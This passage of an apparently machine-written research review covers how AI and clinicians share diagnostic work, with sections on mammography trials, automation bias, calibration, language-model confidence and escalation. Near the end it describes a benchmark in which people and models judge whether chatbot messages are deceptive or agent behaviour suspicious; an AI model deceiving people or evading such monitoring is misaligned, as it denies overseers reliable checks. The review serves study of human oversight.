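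CoDoC also did well in two US tests. On mammograms from a New York hospital, it raised specificity from the radiologists' 84.5% to 90.9% with 53% fewer readings. However, the test set contained only about 30 cancers. A cancer counted only if a biopsy confirmed it within 120 days, so most cancers that the radiologist overlooked would have counted as healthy cases, which inflates the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7%. In the other test, the diagnostic model came from elsewhere and had become less accurate on the new population. CoDoC still outperformed both the model and the radiologists after learning from only 40 local cases. This supports Konuk and colleagues' advice to use a small local sample to choose a new hospital's threshold.

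For tuberculosis, deferral helped only with the less accurate AI systems. Dvijotham and colleagues had chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, readings by radiologists and by five commercial AI systems, and a laboratory test for each person. CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of the systems but didn't improve on the two most accurate.

To find out whether a better rule could have helped, they let CoDoC defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores and tested it on the same cases it had learned from. Even with these advantages, it gained almost nothing over the two best systems. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying radiologists to review a model's uncertain cases. A negative result would rule out only methods that use the score alone. A rule that also used the image or the patient's history might still find cases where the radiologist does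 better.

### Screening trials

Reanalysing old readings can't show how radiologists would behave if AI had already removed the easy cases. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a prospective study of 31,301 women in Spain, which Elías-Cabot and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. They compared ordinary double reading with a strategy in which AI classed low-risk mammograms as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read each of the others with AI support.

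The AI strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. It detected 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, up from 6.3, and recalled 5.5% of women, up from 4.8%. For every 1,000 women, it found one more cancer and recalled seven more women, about six of whom didn't have cancer. The share of recalled women who had cancer stayed at about 13%.

Detection and recall rose for ordinary mammograms but stayed about the same for tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that builds a three-dimensional image. The workload fell by a similar amount for both. A clinic that already uses tomosynthesis might therefore save time without finding more cancers.

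A detection rate includes only the cancers that a screening programme finds. To estimate how many it misses, researchers have to wait for interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. The MASAI trial in Sweden did this after randomly assigning almost 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

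In the AI group, one radiologist read each low-risk mammogram and two read each high-risk one, and the AI also helped them find suspicious areas. The results were:

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse, and it narrowly did.

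The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it came mainly from finding more cancers at screening. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper by an expert panel, gives detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while only 0.2 fewer appeared between screening rounds. Some of the other additional cancers might have been found at the next round, and some might never have caused harm. The panel considers a real benefit more likely than overdiagnosis, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

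MASAI is the strongest evidence here that a programme can safely reduce the number of expert readings. The trial reported a 44% reduction in reading workload. But the AI both decided how many radiologists would read each mammogram and pointed out suspicious areas to them. Either change could explain the additional cancers detected, so the trial doesn't show that sharing out the cases improved detection.

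Studies without random assignment have found similar results. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, by Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, describes PRAIM, which compared double reading with and without AI support in Germany's breast screening programme. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, reports that PRAIM covered 463,094 women and found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, with almost the same recall rate. Because the women were not randomly assigned, differences between the groups may explain part of the gain.

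In the British study *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, AI helped find 11 cancers among 10,889 women, in addition to the 106 that routine screening found. But a coding error kept the images of 4,992 other women from reaching the AI, and the system excluded another 1,260, about a tenth of the women whose images it received. A clinic that reduces its staff because of AI still needs enough radiologists to read the mammograms the AI can't.

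### Sorting by risk and sorting by uncertainty

The Spanish and Swedish programmes used AI to sort mammograms by the risk of cancer. This is different from sorting them by uncertainty, as three imaginary women with calibrated risks show:

| Risk of cancer | Uncertainty, p(1 − p) | Sorted by risk, as in MASAI | Sorted by confidence, as in decision referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | one radiologist | the model clears her |
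| 40% | 0.24 | two radiologists | a radiologist decides |
| 97% | 0.03 | two radiologists | the model flags her |

Although the first and third women both have clear results, sorting by risk gives the third the most attention from experts. That makes sense if the aim is to avoid missing cancer, but it doesn't test whether experts add most where a model is unsure.

In screening, sorting cases by risk and sorting them by uncertainty often agree. Fewer than 1% of women have a cancer that screening can find, so nearly all the clear results are low-risk. The two methods would differ much more in a skin clinic where half the lesions are melanomas. There, sorting by risk would send experts many obvious melanomas that sorting by uncertainty would leave to the model.

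Screening programmes recall women at risks far below 50%, so the woman with a 40% risk needs further tests whatever a second reader thinks. An uncertainty of 0.24 therefore isn't necessarily the best reason for a review either. A second opinion is more likely to change the decision for a woman whose risk is close to the programme's recall threshold, perhaps a few percent.

Neither method protects a woman whose mammogram is unlike the training data if the model wrongly gives it a very low score. Decision referral and CoDoC have the same problem, because they also derive confidence from the diagnostic score. None of these systems separately measures epistemic uncertainty, for example through disagreement within an ensemble. The screening trials therefore support fewer readings of low-risk mammograms, but they are weak evidence about sending ambiguous or unfamiliar cases to experts.

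### Pooling physicians and language models

Another way to share cases is to have both the AI and the experts assess every one, then combine their answers by formula. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) did this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, using 2,133 written case descriptions, or vignettes, from an online platform for medical professionals. The data included 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians. The researchers also asked five language models to each list the five most probable diagnoses for every vignette, in order.

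People and models often use different names for the same disease, so the researchers first matched each answer to an entry in a standard medical vocabulary. They then gave a diagnosis 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second, 1/3 for each third and so on, multiplying the points by a weight for the person or model that gave the answer. The pooled list ranked the diagnoses by total score.

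Suppose a physician and two models have equal weights:

| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | pulmonary embolism | pneumonia |
| Model A | pneumonia | pulmonary embolism |
| Model B | heart failure | pulmonary embolism |

Pulmonary embolism scores 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2, pneumonia scores 1.5 and heart failure scores 1. So pulmonary embolism comes first in the pooled list, although it was first in only one of the three individual lists.

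The researchers set the weights using a fifth of the cases and tested the pooled lists on the rest. Each model had its own weight, which grew when the model was right, especially if the others were wrong. The physicians shared one weight because many had answered only a few cases. With equal weights, mixed groups still generally did better than individual physicians or models.

The five models together outperformed 85% of the physicians. Adding one physician still improved every model, and adding more helped further. For physicians, adding one of the two best models helped more than adding another physician. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average physician, usually helped a little.

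These gains were possible because physicians and models missed different cases. The models omitted the correct diagnosis from their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases, usually in first place. So even with the best model, a physician could supply the missing diagnosis in about a tenth of all cases. Physicians omitted the correct diagnosis from their lists in 49% of cases, and the models listed it in 31% to 51% of those.

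The models agreed with one another more than with physicians, particularly when they were wrong. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom ranked the same wrong diagnosis first. The medical vocabulary contains more than 83,000 disorders, so wrong answers can vary widely while correct answers reinforce each other. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a spot is a melanoma, a dermatologist and a model that are both wrong have given the same answer. The gains on the vignettes may therefore be larger than a clinic could expect on a mammogram or a skin lesion.

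Zöller and colleagues also consider the gains they found an upper limit for clinical practice, because the platform's editors chose cases partly for their educational value. The case's author supplied the correct answer, and the editors checked that the vignette contained enough information to support it. This makes the vignettes a poor test of ambiguous cases, where competent physicians disagree because the information doesn't settle the question. It also means that diagnoses were judged against an expert panel's answer, which might differ from what the patient turned out to have.

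The vignette study also used models far weaker than current ones (Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2 70B). Adding physicians helped the best of the five least and the worst most, so a current model would probably gain less, and might gain nothing, as happened with the best tuberculosis systems. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, tested newer models on 300 difficult published cases, but they graded the quality of the models' opinions rather than pooling them with physicians' diagnoses. Repeating the vignette study with current models would show how much physicians still add.

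Zöller and colleagues suggest saving expert time by asking a second physician only when the first disagrees with the models or isn't confident. This would miss cases where the first physician and the models confidently make the same mistake.

### Why many combinations do worse

A large review of experiments reached a much less encouraging conclusion. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The review expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation:

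| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Together, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Together, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, when people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the two together did worse than the better of the two alone. The first row is relevant to a hospital where the law requires a doctor to decide. The last row is also relevant if the hospital is free to choose.

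These results don't contradict the gains from pooling. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, a person received the AI's output and then made the final decision. With this kind of assistance, the result depends on how well people judge when to trust the AI. Zöller and colleagues combined answers that physicians and models had given independently, so no physician had to make that judgement.

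In one set of experiments in the review, an AI system was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People alone were right on 55% of the hotel reviews and 81% of the birds. With the AI's help, they reached 69% on the hotel reviews, which was worse than the AI alone, and 90% on the birds, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when the AI is wrong.

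This is discouraging for ambiguous cases, where experts are least sure which answer to trust. But the review's average covers very different experiments and doesn't predict the effect in any particular hospital. Some experiments used doctors, and others used students or crowd workers. Only three divided a task in advance so that people and AI did separate parts. Their average effect was positive (0.22) but could easily have been due to chance. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that most of the experiments used simple classifiers and predate today's leading language models.

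*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the same 74 papers and suggests that the experiments may have given people too little chance to learn. The typical experiment had one session, 30 questions and no practice. Only ten papers included conditions in which participants found out the right answers. In those conditions, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (an effect of +0.12), but without feedback they did worse (−0.17).

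The contrast was larger when the AI also explained its answers. The effect was +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Explanations may help people once they have learned when the AI's reasoning is reliable, and mislead them before that. But the positive figure comes from only 24 results, and its credible interval includes zero. No experiment randomly varied whether people got feedback, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways. If Berger and colleagues are right, doctors who rarely learn their patients' outcomes will struggle to work well with AI, even after using it for a long time.

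Bokov and colleagues cite two meta-analyses from 2026 in which clinicians using language models did better on average than clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the effect varied widely, and the risk of bias was substantial. They also cite a randomised trial from 2026 in which doctors did better with AI than with ordinary resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone.

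### Accuracy and calibration

All of these studies measured the quality of final decisions, not whether stated probabilities were right. The mammography studies used measures such as sensitivity, specificity, detection and recall. The vignette study used the share of cases with the correct diagnosis near the top of the list, and Vaccaro and colleagues combined measures of accuracy, error and quality. The evidence on stated probabilities comes from the smaller studies described earlier. Kerrigan and colleagues measured the calibration of combined probabilities on everyday photographs, and Konuk and colleagues measured how well a network's own confidence remained reliable at unfamiliar hospitals.

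Decision referral uses only the order of the scores, and CoDoC learns from past cases whether to rely on the model or the clinician at each score. Both can therefore work well even when the scores are badly calibrated, so their gains in accuracy don't justify telling a patient that a score of 0.90 means a 90% chance of cancer.

The screening studies provide two rough probabilities that a doctor could give a patient. In the Spanish study, about 13% of the women recalled under the AI strategy had cancer. In MASAI, about 1.6 in 1,000 women who got the all-clear with AI-supported screening had an interval cancer. Both are averages over large groups, so a woman whose mammogram was hard to read can't tell from them whether her own risk is higher.

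## How does seeing the model's output change an expert's judgement?

The tests of decision referral and CoDoC used readings that radiologists had made without AI, so their results depend on radiologists reading deferred cases the same way. The formulas for combining judgements also require the expert's answer to be uninfluenced by the model's. But in a clinic, a dermatologist's answer could change if she has seen the model's 70%, or if she knows that a lesion was sent to her because the model's confidence was low.

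### When the system withholds a prediction

*On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was contributing to it. Each clinician read three cases without AI and then six with a model's predictions. About half saw every prediction. For the others, the system withheld some predictions and displayed "the model defers to you" instead.

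The researchers chose the withheld predictions by hand, so that they could study people's reactions separately from the quality of the selection. They picked 28 of the model's 135 predictions, of which only about 10% were right. These are the clinicians' results on those 28:

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses correct | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Conditions present but missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
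| Conditions absent but diagnosed | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Treatment decisions correct | 64% | 53% | 58% |

The fall from 66% to 56% is an example of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. The fall was larger among nurse practitioners and physician assistants (72% to 51%) than among physicians (65% to 59%), though the study was too small to test that difference.

Withholding the predictions restored most of the lost diagnostic accuracy, but the clinicians made different mistakes than they did without AI. They missed 46% of the conditions present instead of 39%, a relative increase of 18%, and they missed 35% more needed treatments. Only the increase in missed treatments was statistically significant. Among 100 patients with a condition and 100 without it, these rates give 46 missed diagnoses and 21 false alarms, compared with 39 and 27 without AI. The total rises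 only from 66 to 67, but if a missed diagnosis is twice as bad as a false alarm, the total harm rises from 105 to 113.

Before seeing these cases, the clinicians had to answer a question to confirm they understood that a withheld prediction was not evidence for or against the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have taken it as a sign that the condition was absent. Conditions with a visible prediction may also have come to mind more easily. Clinicians rated the cases as slightly harder when the system withheld a prediction, which may have changed how they reasoned. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

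The experiment also differs from full deferral because clinicians still saw the model's other predictions for the same patient. They all read the cases without AI first, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the difference. But if radiologists react to deferral in the same way, a deferral system will find fewer cancers than a replay of their old readings predicts.

### How radiologists weigh AI predictions

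*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) studied what happens when radiologists see a model's output. In the study, 227 radiologists gave probabilities for abnormalities on chest X-rays from 324 past patients. A radiologist saw the X-ray alone, or with an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. Some radiologists read the same patients under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart. Others read each patient first without the AI and then with it. This let the researchers compare one person's probabilities for the same X-ray with and without AI. They judged correctness against the average opinion of five chest specialists.

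The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities moved the radiologists' own estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but didn't improve their accuracy on average. Clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula for how radiologists changed their minds. It can be written as

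odds after seeing the AI = (AI's factor)^b × (own odds)^d

The AI's factor is the amount by which its prediction should multiply the odds of the abnormality. An ideal reasoner would give full weight to both the AI's factor (b = 1) and her own reading (d = 1), and would adjust the factor for what she already knows from the X-ray. The radiologists had b = 0.26 and d = 0.87, so they gave the AI much less weight than their own reading. The formula also fitted best when the factor ignored the overlap between the two readings, which means that the radiologists counted shared evidence twice.

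Suppose a radiologist's own probability is 70% and the AI's factor is 9. If the AI's evidence were independent of hers, she should move to 95%. If it added nothing to what she had already seen, she should stay at 70%. With the estimated weights she moves to 79%, too little in the first situation and too much in the second. (This ignores a constant in the formula.)

Ignoring the overlap can even push a radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have some abnormality and the AI gives this patient 40%. Taken alone, that should raise the radiologist's probability. But suppose she has noticed a shadow, and the AI usually gives 70% when there is a shadow like this one. The AI's 40% should then lower her probability slightly, but if she treats it as independent evidence, she will raise her probability instead. The radiologists made this kind of mistake when the AI's probability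 was between 20% and 60%, on average raising their own probabilities when an ideal reasoner would have lowered them.

The researchers divided the readings according to what ignoring the overlap would do, and measured how the AI changed the gap between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict:

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Change in average error with AI |
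|---|---|---|
| a push in the right direction, and not too far | 24.7% | −0.111 |
| a push in the right direction, but possibly too far | 53.8% | +0.033 |
| a push in the wrong direction | 21.5% | +0.043 |

These changes add up to almost exactly zero when weighted by how common they are, which explains how the AI could affect many readings without improving the average.

These radiologists gave AI too little weight, while the clinicians in the abstention study followed wrong predictions too readily. The two results are compatible because someone can underuse good advice and still follow some bad advice. Agarwal and colleagues also prove that giving AI too little weight can't make decisions worse than they would be without AI, as long as the person allows for the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore not be enough, and could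 do harm if they kept counting the same evidence twice.

They conclude that a hospital should give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. When the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, it did better alone than radiologists did with its help. When it was uncertain, radiologists did better without seeing its prediction. Seeing the prediction also made readings about 4% slower. If radiologists learned to combine the evidence correctly, many more cases would be worth reading with AI.

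This policy was calculated from the experiment's data, and nobody in the experiment worked under it. The radiologists who read without AI didn't know whether the AI had been uncertain, but under the policy they could guess that it had. Jabbour and colleagues found more missed treatments in that situation. The specialists' verdict, which served as the right answer, is also an expert opinion, although the main results held under several other definitions.

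### Why better-calibrated confidence may not help

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) found that making an AI look more confident than it was could improve people's final predictions, even when the original confidence was well calibrated. The researchers used thousands of past interactions to predict how people respond to AI advice, then altered the displayed confidence to get the best final answers. They tested this with hundreds of people on four tasks. When people misuse a model's confidence, making that confidence more accurate can therefore be the wrong response.

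One possible explanation is that exaggeration compensates for experts giving advice too little weight. Suppose a dermatologist starts from even odds and responds to advice as if its odds were the square root of the stated odds. A calibrated 80% (odds of 4) then moves her only to 67% (odds of 2). To move her to 80%, the screen would have to show 94%. But that figure would mislead a colleague who takes it literally or a patient who asks what it means. Exaggeration would also stop working if the dermatologist learned that the figures were too high.

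Nalisnick and colleagues report that Cao and colleagues found confidence scores helped people, but the benefit didn't depend on whether the scores were calibrated.

### Calibrating at each level of the expert's confidence

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, offer a different explanation, which applies even to people who respond sensibly to advice. A calibrated probability is right on average over all the cases that receive it, but it may be too high for the cases the expert is suspicious about and too low for the rest, or the reverse.

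Suppose a dermatologist sees 350 patients in person and records whether her suspicion of melanoma is low or high. The model sees only photographs and gives every lesion either 50% or 60%. Biopsies later give these results:

| Dermatologist's suspicion | Model gives 50% | Model gives 60% |
|---|---|---|
| low | 20 melanomas in 100 lesions | 80 melanomas in 100 lesions |
| high | 80 melanomas in 100 lesions | 10 melanomas in 50 lesions |

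The model is perfectly calibrated, since 100 of the 200 lesions in its first column are melanomas and 90 of the 150 in its second. The dermatologist's suspicion is informative too, because melanomas make up 50% of the lesions in her low group and 60% in her high group. Yet when both are at their higher level, only 20% of the lesions are melanomas. (Scratched moles could cause this, if they look irregular in a photograph and the patient also reports a recent change.)

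A sensible dermatologist who calls a lesion melanoma at a given level of suspicion and model probability will also do so if either is higher. The best rule of this kind calls everything melanoma except the lesions with low suspicion and a model probability of 50%, and it gets 250 of the 350 right. Someone who knew the table would get 280 right, but only by calling lesions harmless when suspicion and model probability are both at their highest, which nobody would think of doing from those two figures alone.

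The remedy is to recalibrate the model separately for each level of the dermatologist's suspicion. When her suspicion is low, the system replaces 50% with 20% and 60% with 80%. When it is high, the system replaces 50% with 80% and 60% with 20%. The new figures are still calibrated overall, and she can now get 280 right by following them. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that a sensible rule such as this always exists when the model is calibrated at each level of the expert's confidence, with a loss that shrinks as the calibration error shrinks.

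The proof doesn't show that people will find the rule. The new figure in effect combines the model's judgement with the dermatologist's suspicion, so she would count her suspicion twice if she adjusted the figure for it. The system has to record her suspicion before displaying anything, and it needs enough past outcomes at every level to recalibrate.

The same paper reanalysed 15,063 predictions by 471 people on four tasks, such as recognising cities and detecting sarcasm. Advice improved people's predictions on all four, but people with advice did better than the model alone only on the cities task, where the model's confidence fitted best with their own. The tasks also differed in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

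Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested the idea directly in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. They had 703 people play a card game using a pile of 65 red and black cards. Each player saw 21 of the cards, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile, and said how confident they were. They then saw an AI's calibrated probability that the card was red and could change their guess.

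The researchers controlled which cards were visible to make a player's confidence fit well or badly with the AI's. In the badly fitting group, players tended to see too few red cards when red was more likely than the AI's figure, and too many when it was less likely. Among players whose first guess was not the best one, the share who switched to the best guess was at least 15 percentage points higher in the well-fitting groups than in the badly fitting group. But the groups had also seen different cards, so the AI's confidence wasn't the only difference between them.

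A fourth group gives a fairer test of the remedy. These players saw the same misleading cards as the badly fitting group, but the researchers had used answers from 302 other people to recalibrate the AI's probability at each level of player confidence. This cut the average misfit to about a third. Players who started with the best guess kept it about 2 percentage points more often, and the statistical evidence for this was strong. Players who started with the wrong guess also corrected it about 2 points more often, but the evidence was weak.

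The theory has some experimental support, but the benefit was small and was measured in a card game that needs no expertise. A radiologist's confidence may vary with fatigue or experience in ways that a card player's doesn't, which would make the recalibration outdated.

### Comparing the remedies

A clinic could also change what the expert sees and when. The simplest option is to record her judgement before showing her the model's output. This should prevent anchoring, in which a person's judgement shifts towards the first opinion they encounter.

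*From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that compared showing doctors an AI's opinion before and after they gave their own answers. Seventy doctors worked through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4, a language model since superseded. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing it and 82% afterwards. The difference between 85% and 82% could easily be due to chance, and the trial was too small to detect a difference of less than about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first, a statistically significant difference.

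There is no evidence here that doctors are more accurate when they answer before seeing the AI's output. But the AI alone scored 87%, and anchoring on advice that is usually right does little harm. The result might be different on cases where the AI is often wrong.

The trial also found that doctors' answers anchored the AI. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the AI system. In a sample of 29 of these cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. This happened despite instructions to the AI to disregard the doctor's answers. A clinic that wants two independent opinions therefore has to hide the doctor's answer from the AI as well.

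Recording the expert's first answer is still worthwhile, because the combination formulas and calibration at each confidence level depend on it. It also shows when advice does harm. After doctors saw the AI's opinion, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

A larger study supports hiding the model's answer, but under favourable conditions, since Jabbour and colleagues knew which predictions were wrong. A real system has to estimate this, so it will hide some good advice. Seeing the 107 predictions that were mostly right raised clinicians' accuracy from 80% to 85%. Hiding a mostly right prediction therefore loses about 5 points, while hiding a mostly wrong one gains about 8. On these figures, hiding predictions improves accuracy only if fewer than about 60% of them are right, and many uncertain answers to yes-or-no questions will be close to that limit.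 The estimate is rough because the two sets of cases differed in difficulty, and it ignores the extra missed treatments.

Guided deferral instead gives the expert more information about an uncertain case. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, built a system in which a language model reads reports of spinal scans to find narrowing of the spaces around the nerves. The model handles clear reports itself and defers uncertain ones to an expert, along with a probability, the best reason to think the condition is present and the best reason to think it isn't.

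One study tested guidance on 20 biomedical researchers, none of them spine specialists, using the 30 reports on which the model was least certain. The participants answered first and saw the guidance only if they disagreed with the model. All 20 became more accurate with guidance, and on average they did better than both the model alone and their own unguided answers. They also responded differently to the guidance when the model was right than when it was wrong, so they weren't simply deferring to the model.

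This is the most encouraging of the three results for uncertain cases, but it comes from a small pilot. No group saw the model's answer without the reasons, so the improvement may have come from learning that the model disagreed rather than from the reasons. Specialists would probably gain less than these participants. Strong and colleagues' procedure also doesn't help when the person and the model make the same mistake, because the guidance appears only when they disagree.

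## Can human review and model confidence together catch the errors of language models?

The system for reading spinal-scan reports used a language model's own probability to decide which reports to defer. Developers want to do the same with more varied output, such as factual claims, grades for students' answers, and records of what an AI agent did on someone's computer. People can't read all of it, so review works only if something points them to the output that is probably wrong and they can recognise the errors.

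### Where a language model's confidence comes from

A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, which measures how likely a wording is, not how likely the answer is to be right. Researchers therefore estimate its confidence in other ways. They can ask the model to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100 (stated confidence), or ask the same question several times and use the share of answers that agree. If they have access to the model's internal activity, they can also train a probe, a small classifier that uses this activity to predict whether an answer is right.

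Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared stated confidence with agreement on 17 tasks. They used three open models that reason at length before answering. These are the average AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance, with law also shown separately from the other humanities:

| | Mathematics | Science | Humanities | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
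| Stated confidence, one answer | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 | 0.574 |
| Agreement among eight answers | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 | 0.668 |
| Average of both, two answers | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 | 0.654 |
| Average of both, eight answers | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 | 0.681 |

The average of the two signals, computed from two answers, worked better in all three broad subjects than either signal alone computed from eight. In law, though, a lawyer who reviewed the answers with the lowest stated confidence would be only a little better at finding errors than one who picked answers at random.

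*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's confidence estimates are generally better when it gives them after solving a problem than before, especially in logic and mathematics.

Probes mainly improve calibration. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) examined a forecasting model and found that a probe and the model's stated confidence ranked answers about equally well (AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758). But forecasts with a stated confidence of 93% were right only 70% of the time, and stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.093, compared with 0.044 for the probe. Developers can also train a model to state the probe's estimate. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) did this with Qwen3-14B, and the ECE of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on familiar kinds of question and from 0.542 to 0.113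 on unfamiliar ones.

A model's stated confidence can also change sharply when its accuracy does not. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) asked a model to predict the results of rolling 500 three-sided dice, many of them weighted. When the model was told nothing about the weighting, its average confidence was 91 out of 100. When it was told only that the die was weighted, its average confidence fell to 0.4, though its predictions were about equally far off in both conditions. Perhaps the model assumed that a die was fair unless told otherwise.

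Results for medicine and AI agents are no more reassuring. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) reviews several studies in which medical models' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they were right. Lin and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far. Averaging over whole tasks also hid overconfidence late in a task.

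### Do models hand over when the costs say they should?

An agent that can ask for help needs to weigh its chance of being right against the burden of asking. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight models on this choice. Chow's rule is again the best one. If a wrong action is four times as bad as a handover, the agent should act only when it is at least 75% likely to be right.

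The tasks included predicting hotel cancellations, loan approvals and whether people would label a comment toxic. Each prompt contained a hint with a known accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had their loans approved. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used these choices to estimate the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

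This implicit threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family. For Llama 3.3 70B it was above 100%, so the model tended to escalate even when the hint was very accurate. The prompts hadn't mentioned costs, so none of these thresholds was wrong in itself. But a company that replaced one model with another could get a very different number of handovers without changing its instructions.

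The researchers then removed the hints and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its escalation rate. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 comparisons (66%). GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but only because large errors cancelled out. It underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on some loan applications and overestimated it by up to 27 on some comments.

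Giving the models the costs helped most when they also reasoned for longer. The table shows how often two models made the right choice between acting and escalating when a wrong action cost four times as much as a handover:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

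After training on worked examples of the calculation, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice almost 100% of the time, even on a task it hadn't trained on. But the hint supplied the probability of being right, so the model only had to copy a number and do some arithmetic. Without the hint, it made up a probability and chose correctly about 84% of the time. Training can therefore teach a model to apply the rule, but the rule still needs a reliable probability. Most of the tasks also counted an answer as right if it matched a recorded human decision, so a model that reproduced loan officers' prejudices would score well.

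### People and models on 3,957 safety questions

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) reports the largest test so far of whether people and models can catch each other's errors on safety-relevant tasks. The test has 3,957 items from eight datasets. Some items involve judging whether a chatbot's message is deceptive, an agent's behaviour is suspicious, or a household robot should refuse an instruction. Others test facts, reasoning, cultural knowledge, or judgement of which of two replies a user preferred.

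The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 crowd workers, with three people answering each item in each of three conditions. The most common answer among the three counted as the committee's. Without assistance, the committees were right on 62.5% of items, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model since superseded, was right on 65.3%. They often missed different items:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
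|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Someone who always knew which source to trust would be right on 78.0% of items (49.8 + 12.7 + 15.5). Pairing Sonnet with a second model would help less than pairing it with the committees. On the held-out test items, always choosing correctly between Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash would give 74.9% accuracy, compared with 79.1% for Sonnet and the committees. The two models' errors were also more correlated (0.60) than the errors of people and models (0.41).

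Some of the 12.7% is luck, which no system could exploit. If two people answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, each is right half the time, but at least one of them is right on 75% of the questions. On the deception questions, the committees and Sonnet were each right about 47% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Always picking whichever of them was right would still have scored 61.5%.

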